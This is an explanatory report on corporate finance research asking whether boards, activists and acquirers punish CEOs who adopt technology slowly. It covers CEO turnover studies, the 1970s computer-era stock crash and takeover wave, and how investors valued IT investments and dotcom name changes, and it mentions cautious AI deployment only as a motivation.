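# Do boards and investors punish executives who slow technology adoption?

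## How executives are punished, and how slow adoption can be tested

Companies in the same industry rarely adopt a new technology at the same speed. Some moved years ahead of their competitors when business computing, electronic trading and the internet spread, and the same is happening with artificial intelligence (AI). One possible reason for haste is that a chief executive officer (CEO) who holds back may expect the board to look for a faster replacement, or investors to sell their shares. Whether that expectation is realistic matters for AI safety as well as business history, because a company that deliberately restricts what its AI systems may do can look, from outside, much like one that has fallen behind.

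Slow adoption here means taking up a technology later or less fully than comparable companies, for whatever reason. Cautious deployment means deliberately limiting the speed, scope or autonomy of a technology because of its risks. Caution often slows adoption, but many companies are slow for other reasons, such as a lack of money, old systems that are hard to replace, or managers who do not believe in the technology.

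### Who can punish a CEO

Shareholders in a listed company elect a board of directors, which hires, pays and dismisses the CEO. Dismissal is the harshest punishment. Losing pay is milder and partly automatic, because a CEO who owns company shares, or whose bonus depends on the share price, loses money when the price falls.

Shareholders who dislike a strategy can sell, vote against the directors, or campaign for change. An activist investor, often a hedge fund, buys a stake to press for changes in strategy, management or the board. CEOs leave more often when an activist buys in or institutional investors sell heavily. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) examined 209 cases in which an activist passed the 5% ownership threshold at a US company, and 1,698 in which institutional ownership fell by at least 10 percentage points in a year. In the year of the event, 18%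 of CEOs facing an activist and 17% of those facing a sell-off left office, compared with about 12% in other years. Poor returns usually preceded these events, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the investors' actions.

Acquirers and competitors put pressure on executives from outside the company. An acquirer can replace the managers of the company it buys, and a low share price makes the purchase cheaper. Competitors act indirectly, by taking customers, and the board or shareholders can then punish the CEO for the lost profit. Together these mechanisms create selection pressure, meaning that some companies and managers are replaced by others because of how they behave.

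Boards also have reasons to hesitate, since forcing out a CEO can damage the directors who do it, according to von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*. They studied directors who sat on several boards. After a director took part in a dismissal, the share of votes that shareholders withheld from that director at other companies rose by 1.20 percentage points, on an average of 6.1%. Shareholders reacted to dismissals that pointed to a failure of oversight, such as a late, reactive firing or one with no successor ready, but did not penalize directors for departures that appeared voluntary. A board that wants its CEO gone therefore has some motive to make the departure look like a retirement, which makes dismissals hard to count.

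### How often CEOs lose their jobs

Forced turnover is a CEO departure that researchers classify as a dismissal. Companies need not disclose the true reason for a departure, so researchers infer it, most often with an algorithm that the economist Robert Parrino introduced in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the CEO was fired or left under pressure. It also counts as forced if the CEO is under 60 and either leaves for a reason other than death, illness or another job, or retires with less than six months' notice. Researchers then reclassify the departure as voluntary if the press gives a convincing personal or business reason unrelated to the company, or if the CEO stays on as chair of the board. All other departures count as voluntary.

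By this method, Jenter and Lewellen found that 2.8% of CEOs in their sample of large and mid-sized US companies were forced out in an average year, while 11.7% left for any reason. Earlier studies typically classified between 13% and 21% of departures as forced. Commercial counts can be higher. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) put the forced share at about 33% for the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, between 2017 and 2025. But exechange counts a weak share price as one sign of a forced exit, so its label is poorly suited to testing whether weak performance leads to dismissal.

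The academic label has a similar problem. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, point out that journalists may be more likely to call a departure a firing when the company has done badly. The algorithm also treats a CEO who leaves at 59 as almost certainly dismissed and one who leaves at 60 as almost certainly retired.

Jenter and Lewellen avoid the label altogether. They define performance-induced turnover as a departure that would not have happened had the company performed well, whether or not anyone called it a dismissal. Their simpler method starts from companies whose shares did best, and assumes that CEOs there leave for reasons unrelated to performance. Any higher departure rate at worse-performing companies then measures the effect of performance:

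performance-induced rate = (total rate − unrelated rate) ÷ (1 − unrelated rate)

In the worst-performing tenth of companies, 18.7% of CEOs leave in a year, compared with 7.7% in the best-performing tenth. The estimated rate of departures over performance in the worst tenth is therefore (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year. The division allows for CEOs who would have left that year anyway. Across all companies, the average is 4.4% a year, or 38% of departures. This is probably too low, because even in the top tenth a few CEOs may leave over performance. A second method, which estimates performance-related and other departures jointly, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

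The gap between these numbers and the 2.8% forced rate comes from departures that the algorithm counts as voluntary. These supposedly voluntary departures run at 6.8% a year among the top 5% of performers and 13.7% among the bottom 5%. A test of whether slow adopters lose their jobs should therefore examine all departures as well as announced firings.

Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards give performance from three years ago about a third of the weight they give performance from one year ago, and mostly ignore anything older. If a cautious CEO's restraint lowers returns for three years and raises them in the sixth, the CEO faces the danger of removal well before there is evidence that the restraint was wise.

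### Blame for events outside the CEO's control

Boards are more likely to fire CEOs when the whole industry does badly, according to *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015). In theory, a board should compare its CEO with others in the same industry and disregard shocks that hit everyone. The paper covers 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures at US companies from 1993 to 2009. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure. The effect was mostly on CEOs who were already behind their peers, while CEOs ahead of their peers were largely safe in good times and bad.

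Jenter and Kanaan list several possible explanations. Boards may mistake bad luck for bad management. They may also learn more about a CEO in a downturn, because it tests abilities that good times hide or changes the skills the job requires. In an industry where a few companies dominate, a CEO's own decisions may have helped cause the downturn.

The finding that boards blame CEOs for industry slumps is disputed. In the version of their paper published in 2018, Fee and colleagues call the link between industry performance and turnover "weak and fragile", and show that small changes in the statistical model can alter the result. They found little sign of such blame when they measured stock returns in different ways. They do confirm that CEOs whose companies trail their industry are more likely to leave, and describe that result as extremely robust. Other evidence suggests that boards nonetheless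 react to noise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that boards are less likely to dismiss a CEO whose company barely beat the S&P 500 than one whose company barely missed it.

The dispute matters here because new technology often disrupts a whole industry at once. If new competitors take customers from every established company that built its business on the older technology, returns fall across the industry. If Jenter and Kanaan are right, more CEOs of the weaker established companies then lose their jobs, including some who adopted the new technology promptly. A wave of CEO departures in a disrupted industry is therefore poor evidence that boards punish slow adoption.

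### The direct and indirect channels

CEOs can lose their jobs over slow adoption in two ways. In the direct channel, the board or investors push the CEO out because they object to the slowness itself, even though results are no worse than at other companies. In the indirect channel, slowness damages results and the CEO loses the job because of those results, even if nobody involved has an opinion about the technology.

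There is good reason to think that slow adoption can lead to an executive's departure indirectly, by harming the company's results. The link between poor results and departure is well established, and delay can harm results. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* covers 450 listed companies that launched products late. Their return on assets, a measure of profit relative to the size of the business, showed a median abnormal decline of 2.70% to 3.44% over three years, depending on the method. But launching a product late is different from adopting a technology late, and a company that waits may also avoid expensive mistakes, so whether slow adoption hurts results has to be established separately for each technology.

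Some evidence, though less, suggests that CEOs can also lose their jobs directly because investors disagree with them, even without bad results. *Disagreement-induced CEO turnover* (Huang, Maharjan and Thakor, 2020) found that CEOs were more likely to be forced out when investors disagreed more with management about the right decisions, even after controlling for performance. A 2013 version of the paper reported a stronger effect where CEOs were less entrenched, meaning less protected by law, voting rights, long tenure or a friendly board. However, the study concerns disagreement in general, and disagreement over technology may be too small a part of it to matter.

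Under the indirect channel, the motive for delay doesn't matter, so a CEO who delayed to prevent an accident and one who delayed out of inertia face the same risk if their returns fall equally. Under the direct channel, the motive might matter if investors can recognize it and believe it, but often they cannot. In *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, Mitchell (2023) notes that some product delays result from technical setbacks or quality problems, while companies choose others, for example to protect sales of an existing product. A company in technical trouble has a strong incentive to describe its delay as prudence.

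### Four tests

If boards and investors do punish slow adoption, four things should be observable:

1. **Departures.** CEOs of slow adopters leave office more often than CEOs of comparable companies with equal performance.
2. **Targeting.** Activists or acquirers single out slow adopters.
3. **Share prices.** A company's shares fall on news that it will adopt a technology later than investors expected.
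4. **Successors.** The CEOs who replace slow adopters speed up adoption.

The departures test calls for a turnover regression. The researcher lists every CEO in every year, records a 1 if the CEO left and a 0 otherwise, and estimates how the probability of leaving varies with several factors at once:

probability of departure = Φ(a + b × performance + c × slow adoption + controls)

Φ is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the controls include the CEO's age and the company's size. A positive *c* means CEOs of slow adopters leave more often at the same level of performance, as the direct channel implies.

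An invented example shows why the performance term is needed. Suppose 18% of CEOs leave in a year of poor returns and 8% in a year of good returns, regardless of how quickly their companies adopt technology. Among 100 slow adopters, 70 have poor returns; among 100 prompt adopters, 30 do. Then 15 slow adopters lose their CEOs, compared with 11 prompt adopters. A simple comparison suggests that boards punish slowness, but a regression that holds returns constant gives a *c* of zero, because the whole difference comes from returns, the indirect channel. A zero here would not mean that slowness is safe, since CEOs of slow adopters are still more likely to leave.

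Several things can distort *c*. Boards see information that outsiders do not, and a badly managed company may be slow with technology and weak in many other ways. If investors already expect a better CEO, the share price may rise before the departure and hide how poor performance had been. Causation can also run backwards, since a CEO close to retirement may leave a large technology project to a successor. Data on departures are plentiful. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) provides public data on the reasons for departures at some 1,500 large US companies. It is harder to match these records with a reliable measure of when and why each company adopted a technology.

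The targeting test can be biased because activists and acquirers like cheap companies. Cheapness is often measured by Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Slow adopters may have a low q for unrelated reasons and attract a campaign because of it. In Jenter and Lewellen's sample, the CEOs who left in the year an activist arrived had trailed their industry by 17% over the preceding three years. Even when an activist complains about technology, the complaint may come after others about costs and dividends. The test can also be biased in the opposite direction, because the threat of attack may push exposed companies to adopt quickly, so that the remaining slow adopters are largely those whom nobody can dislodge. The test is still worth running because campaigns affect whether CEOs keep their jobs. Holding share performance constant, Jenter and Lewellen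 estimate that an activist event in the current or previous year raises performance-induced turnover from 6.3% to 11.9% a year.

For share prices the usual tool is the event study, which MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out step by step. The researcher picks an event window, often the day of an announcement and the day after. Data from an earlier estimation window, perhaps the preceding 120 trading days, show how the share normally moves with the market:

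share's return = α + β × market's return + error

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that this equation predicts. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1% on the day a company announces a delay, the equation predicts that the share will fall by 1.2%. If the share falls by 4.2%, the abnormal return is −3%. This proves little for a single company whose return regularly differs from the prediction by 2%. But the typical error in an average over 100 unrelated announcements is only 0.2%, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a mean of −3%.

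*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* found that announcements of late product launches at 101 companies cut market value by 5.25% on average. Those companies had promised a date and missed it. Companies that are slow to adopt a technology seldom announce it, so researchers have few events to study, and one or two companies can dominate the average. If the news leaks early, part of the price fall happens before the period being measured. Other news may also arrive on the same day, and a delay may reveal deeper trouble in the company. A price fall reflects investors' expectations of lower profits more than their judgment of the CEO. It punishes the CEO only if it reduces their pay or leads to a takeover or action by the board.

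The successors test is whether a new CEO changes the policy. Huang and colleagues found that disagreement between investors and management declined after forced departures, and that companies were more likely to hire an outsider when disagreement with the departing CEO had been greater. Both results are consistent with a board replacing a CEO to change course. The test is harder to apply to technology because adoption tends to rise everywhere as a technology matures and gets cheaper, so a successor will usually oversee more of it than a predecessor did. New CEOs also revise many policies at once. A fair test compares the successor's company with similar slow adopters that kept their CEO over the same years, to see whether a gap in adoption opens only after the handover.

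## Computerization and takeovers, 1970s and 1980s

Intel began advertising the first microprocessor, a computer processor on a single chip, in late 1971. In 1973 and 1974 the US stock market lost about half its value, and it stayed low for a decade. Some economists have linked the two events, arguing that share prices fell as soon as investors realized that computers would transform business and that established companies would be slow to use them. If they are right, slow adoption cost shareholders a great deal of money. Whether executives also lost their jobs over it depends on what boards and acquirers did afterwards.

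### The case that investors foresaw slow adoption

New technologies often begin in small private companies. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) point out in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* that such a company adds nothing to the stock market's value until it lists its shares or a listed company buys it. Good news about information technology (IT) could therefore lower the market at first, by hurting listed companies that would keep using older methods, and raise it only years later.

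In *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) developed this idea into a model and tested it. The ratio of the total value of US shares to gross domestic product (GDP) fell from above 1 in 1972 to 0.45 by 1974. It stayed near that level for a decade, then climbed above 2 by 2000. To explain the pattern, they assume that investors could see the IT revolution coming by early 1973. Intel had released a second microprocessor in 1972, and investors could expect rapid progress in hardware and software. They accept that the news may have arrived in stages between 1968 and 1974.

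Hobijn and Jovanovic also assume that incumbents, meaning companies established before the new technology, resisted IT partly because their equipment was designed for older methods and few of their employees could program. But Hobijn and Jovanovic put more weight on the self-interest of managers and staff. They suggest that a CEO with a generous guaranteed payoff has little reason to learn anything new.

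Finally, Hobijn and Jovanovic assume that takeovers were a weak remedy. An acquirer may have to buy out the managers and other insiders, and shareholders may hold out for most of the gain. They estimate that a takeover would go ahead only if it could raise the company's value by at least about 40%. A company could therefore fall well short of its potential without attracting a bid, and many inefficient companies survived until the mid-1980s.

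This argument depends on boards failing to punish slow CEOs. If investors had expected boards to replace any CEO who resisted computers, they would have had less reason to mark down the company's shares. So if the theory is right, the crash suggests that boards were unlikely to dismiss a CEO just for adopting computers slowly.

Some simple arithmetic shows how news about the distant future can cut a share price today. A share is worth the sum of its future dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Suppose each year's dividend counts for 4% less than the previous year's. A company that will pay $1 a year forever is then worth $25:

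1 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 25

Now suppose investors learn that new competitors will make the company worthless in 12 years. Its value falls immediately to $9.70:

(1 − 0.96¹²) ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 9.7

That is a drop of 61% before the company's profits have changed. It is also the largest drop that Hobijn and Jovanovic's model can produce. The model can match the depth of the crash only under the exaggerated assumption that incumbents became worthless, which Hobijn and Jovanovic concede did not happen.

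The later history of the incumbents gives the theory some support. Relative to GDP, the companies listed in 1972 lost more than half their value within a few years and never fully recovered. They lost market share faster than the companies listed in 1948 or 1960 had at the same age, so the ordinary decline of old companies doesn't fully explain the loss. When the market recovered, most of the gain came from newcomers. Companies already listed in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in the market's value between 1981 and 1996, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000). Shares in small companies also outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large ones, by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Jovanovic thinks this was probably because large companies resisted the new technology.

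### Oil and other explanations

The usual explanation for the crash is the jump in oil prices in late 1973. Hobijn and Jovanovic compared 52 sectors of the economy to test this against another explanation, that investors feared computers would make incumbents obsolete. The sectors that later used computers most should have fallen furthest if investors had that fear, and the heaviest users of oil should have fallen furthest if oil was to blame.

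The results fit the computer explanation better than the oil explanation. The correlation between a sector's fall in 1972–74 and its later use of IT was 0.35, while the correlation with its use of oil was −0.23, the opposite of what the oil explanation predicts. Service companies outside finance lost 72% of their value, and manufacturers lost 45%. Hobijn and Jovanovic add that the market did not fall similarly after another large oil shock in 1979. They also argue that expensive oil should hurt current profits more than later ones, because companies eventually find substitutes, so share values should have fallen by less than output, but they fell by much more.

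However, a correlation of 0.35 means that later IT use accounts for only about 12% of the variation between sectors. Hobijn and Jovanovic measured IT use in 1996, so they had to assume that investors in 1973 knew which sectors would computerize over the next two decades. The ranking of sectors is also sensitive to the sample and measure. When they repeated the exercise on a less representative sample and counted companies' debt as well as their shares, finance, insurance and real estate lost only 20%, against 34% for manufacturing, even though finance was a heavy user of computers.

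The main critic of the theory is Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*. He built a model of the whole economy in which households decide how much to save. In his model, news of a better future technology has no effect on companies' value relative to their assets (Tobin's q). The technology's arrival can lower q by as much as it actually fell, but only if investment doubles and output and consumption grow strongly, whereas the US economy stagnated. When Peralta-Alva added the slowdown in productivity growth that began at about the same time, the model fitted the wider economy much better but explained a fall of only 20%. He also points out that every broad industry lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974, so investors were evidently not singling out companies that would be slow with computers.

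No rival explanation is clearly established. Peralta-Alva reports an estimate from his own work with a co-author that the energy crisis explains more than half of the fall, because it prompted energy-saving inventions that made older equipment obsolete. Another model, in which more expensive energy only raises costs, explains a drop of 2%. Estimates of the effect of taxes and regulation range from half of the fall to almost nothing.

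Hobijn and Jovanovic expect the ratio of share values to GDP to fall and then rise after any major technological shift. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found no comparable collapse in the early years of electrification in *General Purpose Technologies* (2003). They suggested in *Mergers as Reallocation* (2002) that one reason may be that railways dominated the thin stock market of the 1890s.

Fear of slow adoption may therefore have contributed to the crash, but it probably did not cause most of it. Even the part it did cause need not reflect bad management. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001), the published version of the theory, describes incumbents as "not ready to implement" IT, which could equally mean that they were unable to adopt it or unwilling to. In another paper, Jovanovic and Rousseau argue that established companies invested little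 because of the cost of making new equipment work with old. If cost was the obstacle, a board that fired its CEO in 1975 would have gained little, since the successor would have faced the same cost.

### Boards and the takeover wave

Michael Jensen, a finance professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case that boards neglected their duty in these years. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993), he argued that technological and other changes since 1973 had created a new industrial revolution, and that boards had seldom responded to it before a crisis. Directors owned few shares, depended on the CEO for information and valued politeness over criticism. In Jensen's view, hostile takeovers and leveraged buyouts (purchases financed mostly with debt) forced companies to respond when boards had not, until political opposition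 and the courts curbed them at the end of the 1980s.

Jovanovic gives a similar chronology, in which mergers and acquisitions surged relative to GDP in 1980 and a wave of hostile takeovers followed. Raiders financed these takeovers with "junk bonds", the high-interest debt of risky borrowers. Between 1950 and 1996, mergers tended to increase after large companies had lost value relative to small ones. By 1990 large companies had regained their 1968 relative position. Jovanovic credits this partly to the threat of takeover and perhaps also to the growing use of stock options in managers' pay.

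However, Jensen's main complaint was excess capacity rather than slow adoption. Radial tires, for example, lasted several times longer than the older kind, so the world needed fewer tire factories, and he wanted managers to close the surplus ones. He also faulted General Motors for spending far more on research and equipment in the 1980s than the results justified. A CEO could therefore fail Jensen's standard by investing too much in new technology. The 1989 buyout of the tobacco and food company RJR Nabisco, which Jovanovic treats as the end of the junk-bond era, is not an obvious case of technological delay either.

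Jovanovic and Rousseau tie takeovers more closely to technology. In *Mergers as Reallocation* they argue that takeovers played a major role in speeding the spread of new technology, because they move buildings, machines and staff to managers who can use them better. Suppose a company's assets are worth *q* with the old technology and *Q* with the new one. An acquirer that already uses the new technology can buy the assets for *q* and convert them, which becomes more expensive per unit as it converts more at once. Acquisitions continue until

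cost of converting one more unit = *Q* − *q*

The lower the price of slow adopters, the more of them acquirers buy. As conversion proceeds, *q* rises toward *Q* and the takeovers stop.

Some of the evidence fits. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite research showing that factories which changed owners had been less productive than others beforehand and improved faster afterwards. But new owners can raise productivity in many ways unrelated to computers. A more specific prediction is that takeovers should be most common in the sectors adopting the new technology fastest. For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau found a correlation of 0.74 across sectors between the growth of its use and the value of the companies acquired. For IT, the correlation was only 0.22, too weak to rule out chance. The IT figures also compare the growth of computer use in the 1990s with acquisitions from 1997 to 2000, so they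 do not test whether the raiders of the 1980s targeted companies that were slow to computerize.

The timing of IT adoption doesn't show whether takeovers sped it up. Some sectors made no substantial use of IT until after 1985, when the takeover wave was already well under way. But computers were also becoming much cheaper, and adoption would probably have accelerated anyway.

### What managers did when takeovers became harder

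A better way to isolate the effect of the takeover threat is to see what managers do when it weakens. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tried this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using the "business combination" laws that 30 US states passed between 1985 and 1991. These laws made hostile takeovers harder by stopping a bidder from merging with its target for several years unless the target's board had agreed in advance.

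A company falls under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not the state where it operates. New York passed its law in 1985 and Delaware in 1988. So in 1986, an Ohio factory whose owner was incorporated in New York could be next to one whose owner was incorporated in Delaware. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the first owner had the new protection. Bertrand and Mullainathan used US census data to make many such comparisons, before and after each law.

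Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose at companies protected from takeovers, especially for white-collar workers. These companies closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Protected managers would be expected to open more plants if they mainly wanted to build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers instead prefer a quiet life, in which they avoid difficult decisions and conflict with their staff.

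This evidence comes closer than any other from the period to showing that the threat of takeover made managers change things faster. But it concerns plants and wages, so extending it to computers is an inference. A manager who opens no new plants may also be slow to adopt technology, or may put the latest machines into the old plants.

Later researchers have questioned whether the laws affected the threat of takeover. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016), argue that the laws added little protection, because boards could already use a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake by letting all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon examined five decades of hostile bids in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2017) and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect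 on them. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry, in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), add that some companies lobbied for the laws, and that court rulings and earlier statutes changed how much protection each law gave. They show that the results of studies like the one above can change once researchers account for these factors.

If hostile bids were no rarer after the laws, something other than the laws may explain the changes in plants and wages. Managers might still have felt safer, which would be enough to change their behavior, but the study cannot show that. The study is suggestive evidence that takeover pressure speeds up change, but it is too uncertain to support an estimate of how much.

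### How a low share price attracts bidders

All these accounts assume that a low share price invites a takeover, but for years several studies found little or no connection. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011) explain in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* that investors who expect a bid push the price up in advance. Likely targets therefore do not look cheap, and a simple comparison of share prices and takeovers understates the effect of a low price.

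The study covered 6,555 bids for US companies between 1980 and 2007. For each company, the researchers estimated a discount, meaning how far its valuation fell below that of successful companies. In one version, the benchmark was the company at the 80th percentile of the same industry. They then looked for price falls unrelated to the company itself. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares in everything it holds, which can depress prices for up to two years. The researchers used the sales that such withdrawals would imply, and left out funds that specialize in one industry, because investors might leave those over news about the industry.

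An increase in the discount from the 25th to the 75th percentile raised a company's chance of receiving a bid in the following year by about 7 percentage points, which is more than the average chance of 6.2%. Without the correction for anticipated bids, the estimate was 1 percentage point.

This supports one step in the argument that slow adoption leads to punishment. If investors lower a slow adopter's share price relative to its competitors, a takeover bid becomes considerably more likely. The reason for the low price hardly matters, since bids also become more likely when the price falls because of withdrawals from a mutual fund, which don't reflect how well the companies it owns are managed. Cautious companies that investors undervalue would therefore be exposed to takeovers too.

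The result also has limits as an account of the 1970s and 1980s. The first version of the discount compares companies within an industry, so it would not rise in a crash that hit them all equally, as the 1973–74 crash largely did. Edmans and colleagues left out financial companies, which were among the heaviest users of computers, and did not examine why particular shares were cheap.

### The executives in charge

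The evidence from this period is relevant to two of the four tests, departures and targeting. It shows that acquirers targeted cheap companies and suggests, more weakly, that being slow to adopt computers helped make companies cheap. None of these studies tests whether individual slow adopters received more bids than similar companies. Researchers have studied buyouts and computer investment more directly, but mostly for deals after 1990.

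None of the studies matches the careers of individual CEOs to their companies' use of computers, so there is almost no evidence on whether slow adopters lost their jobs more often at equal performance. The timing suggests that many did not. If investors recognized the problem in 1973 and takeovers forced change only in the early to mid-1980s, the delay was about ten years. In Jenter and Lewellen's more recent sample, 11.7% of CEOs left in an average year. At that rate, fewer than 30% of the CEOs in office in 1973 would still have been there in 1983. Most of those who had ignored the microprocessor would have retired or moved on, and their successors would have faced the takeovers.

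## How investors priced computer spending and the internet, 1990s and 2000s

US companies announced hundreds of computer projects in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers could measure how share prices responded to each announcement. If investors wanted faster adoption, prices should have risen on the news. On average they hardly moved, although they rose for the most ambitious projects.

### Announcements of computer projects

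*The Impact of Information Technology Investment Announcements on the Market Value* (Dos Santos, Peffers and Mauer, 1993) examined 97 IT investments by financial and manufacturing companies between 1981 and 1988. It found no abnormal return on average and concluded that a typical project was worth about what it cost. Investors have no reason to pay more for a company's shares if it spends $10 million on a system they expect to bring in $10 million.

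The average included innovative investments, which raised a company's value, and follow-up investments, which did not. An investment was innovative if the company was the first to use a technology or the first to offer a product that depended on it. The pattern was the same in finance and manufacturing.

Im, Dow and Grover (2001), in *A Reexamination of IT Investment and the Market Value of the Firm*, extended the sample to 238 companies, with announcements up to 1996. They found that investors' reaction depended on the company's size and the date of the announcement.

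The most detailed of these studies, *The Value Relevance Of Announcements Of Transformational Information Technology Investments* (Dehning, Richardson and Zmud, 2003), pooled the two earlier samples with a third, for a total of 353 announcements from 1981 to 1996, and sorted the projects by purpose. The returns below run from the day before each announcement to the day after.

| Purpose of the project | Average abnormal return |
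|---|---|
| Automate: replace human labor | 0.05% |
| Inform: give managers or staff more information | 0.40% |
| Transform: redefine how the company or its industry works | 1.51% |

Only transforming projects had a statistically significant return, and they made up 48 of the 315 announcements detailed enough to classify. In industries that IT was already transforming, companies gained an average of 1.41% from announcing a project of any kind. Dehning and colleagues think these results explain the earlier findings on size and date, because small companies can reorganize more easily and IT was transforming more industries as time passed.

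Dehning and colleagues also expected shares to fall when a company announced a project less ambitious than its industry's usual use of IT, since the news would show that the company was behind. Shares did not fall after the 72 announcements they classified this way. The estimated effect was slightly positive, but too small to distinguish from zero.

The purpose of the project, the industry and the control variables together account for only about 3% of the variation in returns, so they explain little of how any one company's shares moved. The averages are also sensitive to a few cases. Dehning and colleagues dropped two companies with very large gains, because one reported good earnings the day after announcing its project and the other announced a restructuring on the same day as its project. Without those two companies, Dehning and colleagues could not reproduce a finding by Chatterjee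 and colleagues (2002) that investors favor spending on IT infrastructure.

A larger problem is that even a company announcing a modest project is adopting something, while the slowest adopters announce nothing. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if it installs a system that its competitors already have, and $95 if it does not. If investors think there is a 95% chance that it will, the shares trade at $99.75. News that the company is going ahead would raise them by 0.25%, which these studies could not reliably detect. News that it had decided against the system would lower them by almost 5%. Investors may therefore penalize companies that skip routine projects, even though the studies found no reaction when companies announced them.

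### What a dollar of computers was worth

Other research compares companies' total market values instead of daily price changes. *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) reports that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of market value, with estimates ranging from about $4 to $20 depending on the statistical model. On its face, this is a large reward for buying computers.

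Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt explained why it is not in *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), a set of comments from a conference on measuring capital. Their starting point is a regression across companies:

market value = a × ordinary capital + b × computers + c × other assets + error

In theory each coefficient should be close to 1, because if a dollar of machinery added $3 to a company's value, companies would keep buying machinery until the extra gain disappeared. The estimates for ordinary capital and other assets were close to 1, but *b* was about 10.

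Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to an asset missing from the equation. To get much use out of a new system, a company has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and change who makes which decisions. Accountants treat most of this spending as a current expense, so the resulting "organizational capital" does not appear on the balance sheet. If companies with more computers also have more organizational capital, the estimate for computers includes the value of both:

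estimated b = value of $1 of computers + (organizational capital per $1 of computers × value of $1 of organizational capital)

If there is $9 of organizational capital for each dollar of computers, and both are worth what they cost, *b* is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10.

The first of three pieces of evidence for this reading comes from interviews with the managers of 91 large IT projects. Hardware made up only 11% of the projects' initial cost and software 18%. The rest went on deployment, training and redesigning procedures. Each dollar of hardware therefore came with about $8 of other spending.

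The timing also fits the explanation that hardware arrives at once while reorganization takes years. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared changes over a single year, *b* was indistinguishable from 1, but over periods longer than three years it rose to roughly its full size. In a 1996 survey of 400 large companies, those that combined heavy IT investment with decentralized decisions and skilled staff had substantially higher market values than the others.

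On this account, a CEO who bought computers but changed nothing else could expect to raise the company's value by little more than the computers' price. The estimate also does not show that investors punished companies without computers. A company that skipped a $10 investment worth $10 had a lower market value, but it had also saved $10. Its shareholders lost out only if the investment would have been worth more than it cost.

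Robert Hall, an economist at Stanford University, argued that Wal-Mart, Dell and eBay had earned large gains from their new ways of doing business, beyond what they had spent on them. Investors valued Wal-Mart at six times its cumulative investment. A competitor that could have done the same but did not probably gave up valuable gains.

The size of the estimate is in dispute. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, notes that a rise in a company's value may lead it to buy more computers, rather than the reverse. He studied 253 large companies in the 1990s. In simple regressions, each dollar of IT was associated with between $1.91 and $3.19 of company value. The higher figures partly reflected cash, which companies with a lot of IT, such as Microsoft, also tended to hold in large amounts. When Cummins corrected for reverse causation and valued companies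 by analysts' profit forecasts instead of their share prices, the estimate fell to $1.72, or 72 cents of organizational capital per dollar of IT.

Cummins also found a weakness in the original results. If *b* is high because it stands in for hidden organizational capital, it should fall once the regression includes a direct measure of how companies are organized, but it barely changed in an early version of the study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that methods like Cummins's remove the most important effect, that of organizational capital, along with the bias.

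The true figure could therefore be well below $10. But both sides attribute the extra value to how companies used their computers rather than to the purchase alone. Later work suggests few companies captured much of this value. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, estimate that IT-related intangibles made up about 25% of companies' total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" companies held a disproportionate share.

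### Names and letters

Investors cannot easily see organizational capital, and Baruch Lev, an accounting professor at New York University, warned that company accounts do not let them distinguish it from hype when they value a company. Investors valued the energy company Enron at $70 billion in 2000, and many regarded it as a model of the new economy. Lev found no significant research spending in its last three annual reports, but about $8 billion of investment in physical assets, mainly power plants and gas pipelines. If investors cannot observe whether a company is adopting a technology, they may reward outward signs of adoption instead.

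*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, nearly 50 times the average gain from a transforming IT project. The effect was similar whether a company did most of its business on the internet or hardly any.

Cooper and colleagues found no decline in the period after the announcement and described the gain as apparently permanent. But a gain that lasts throughout the period studied can still depend on a boom. Hall noted that investors valued Yahoo at $130 billion in February 2000 and at about $5 billion roughly two years later. He did not think the whole boom was irrational, and pointed out that eBay had kept almost all its value.

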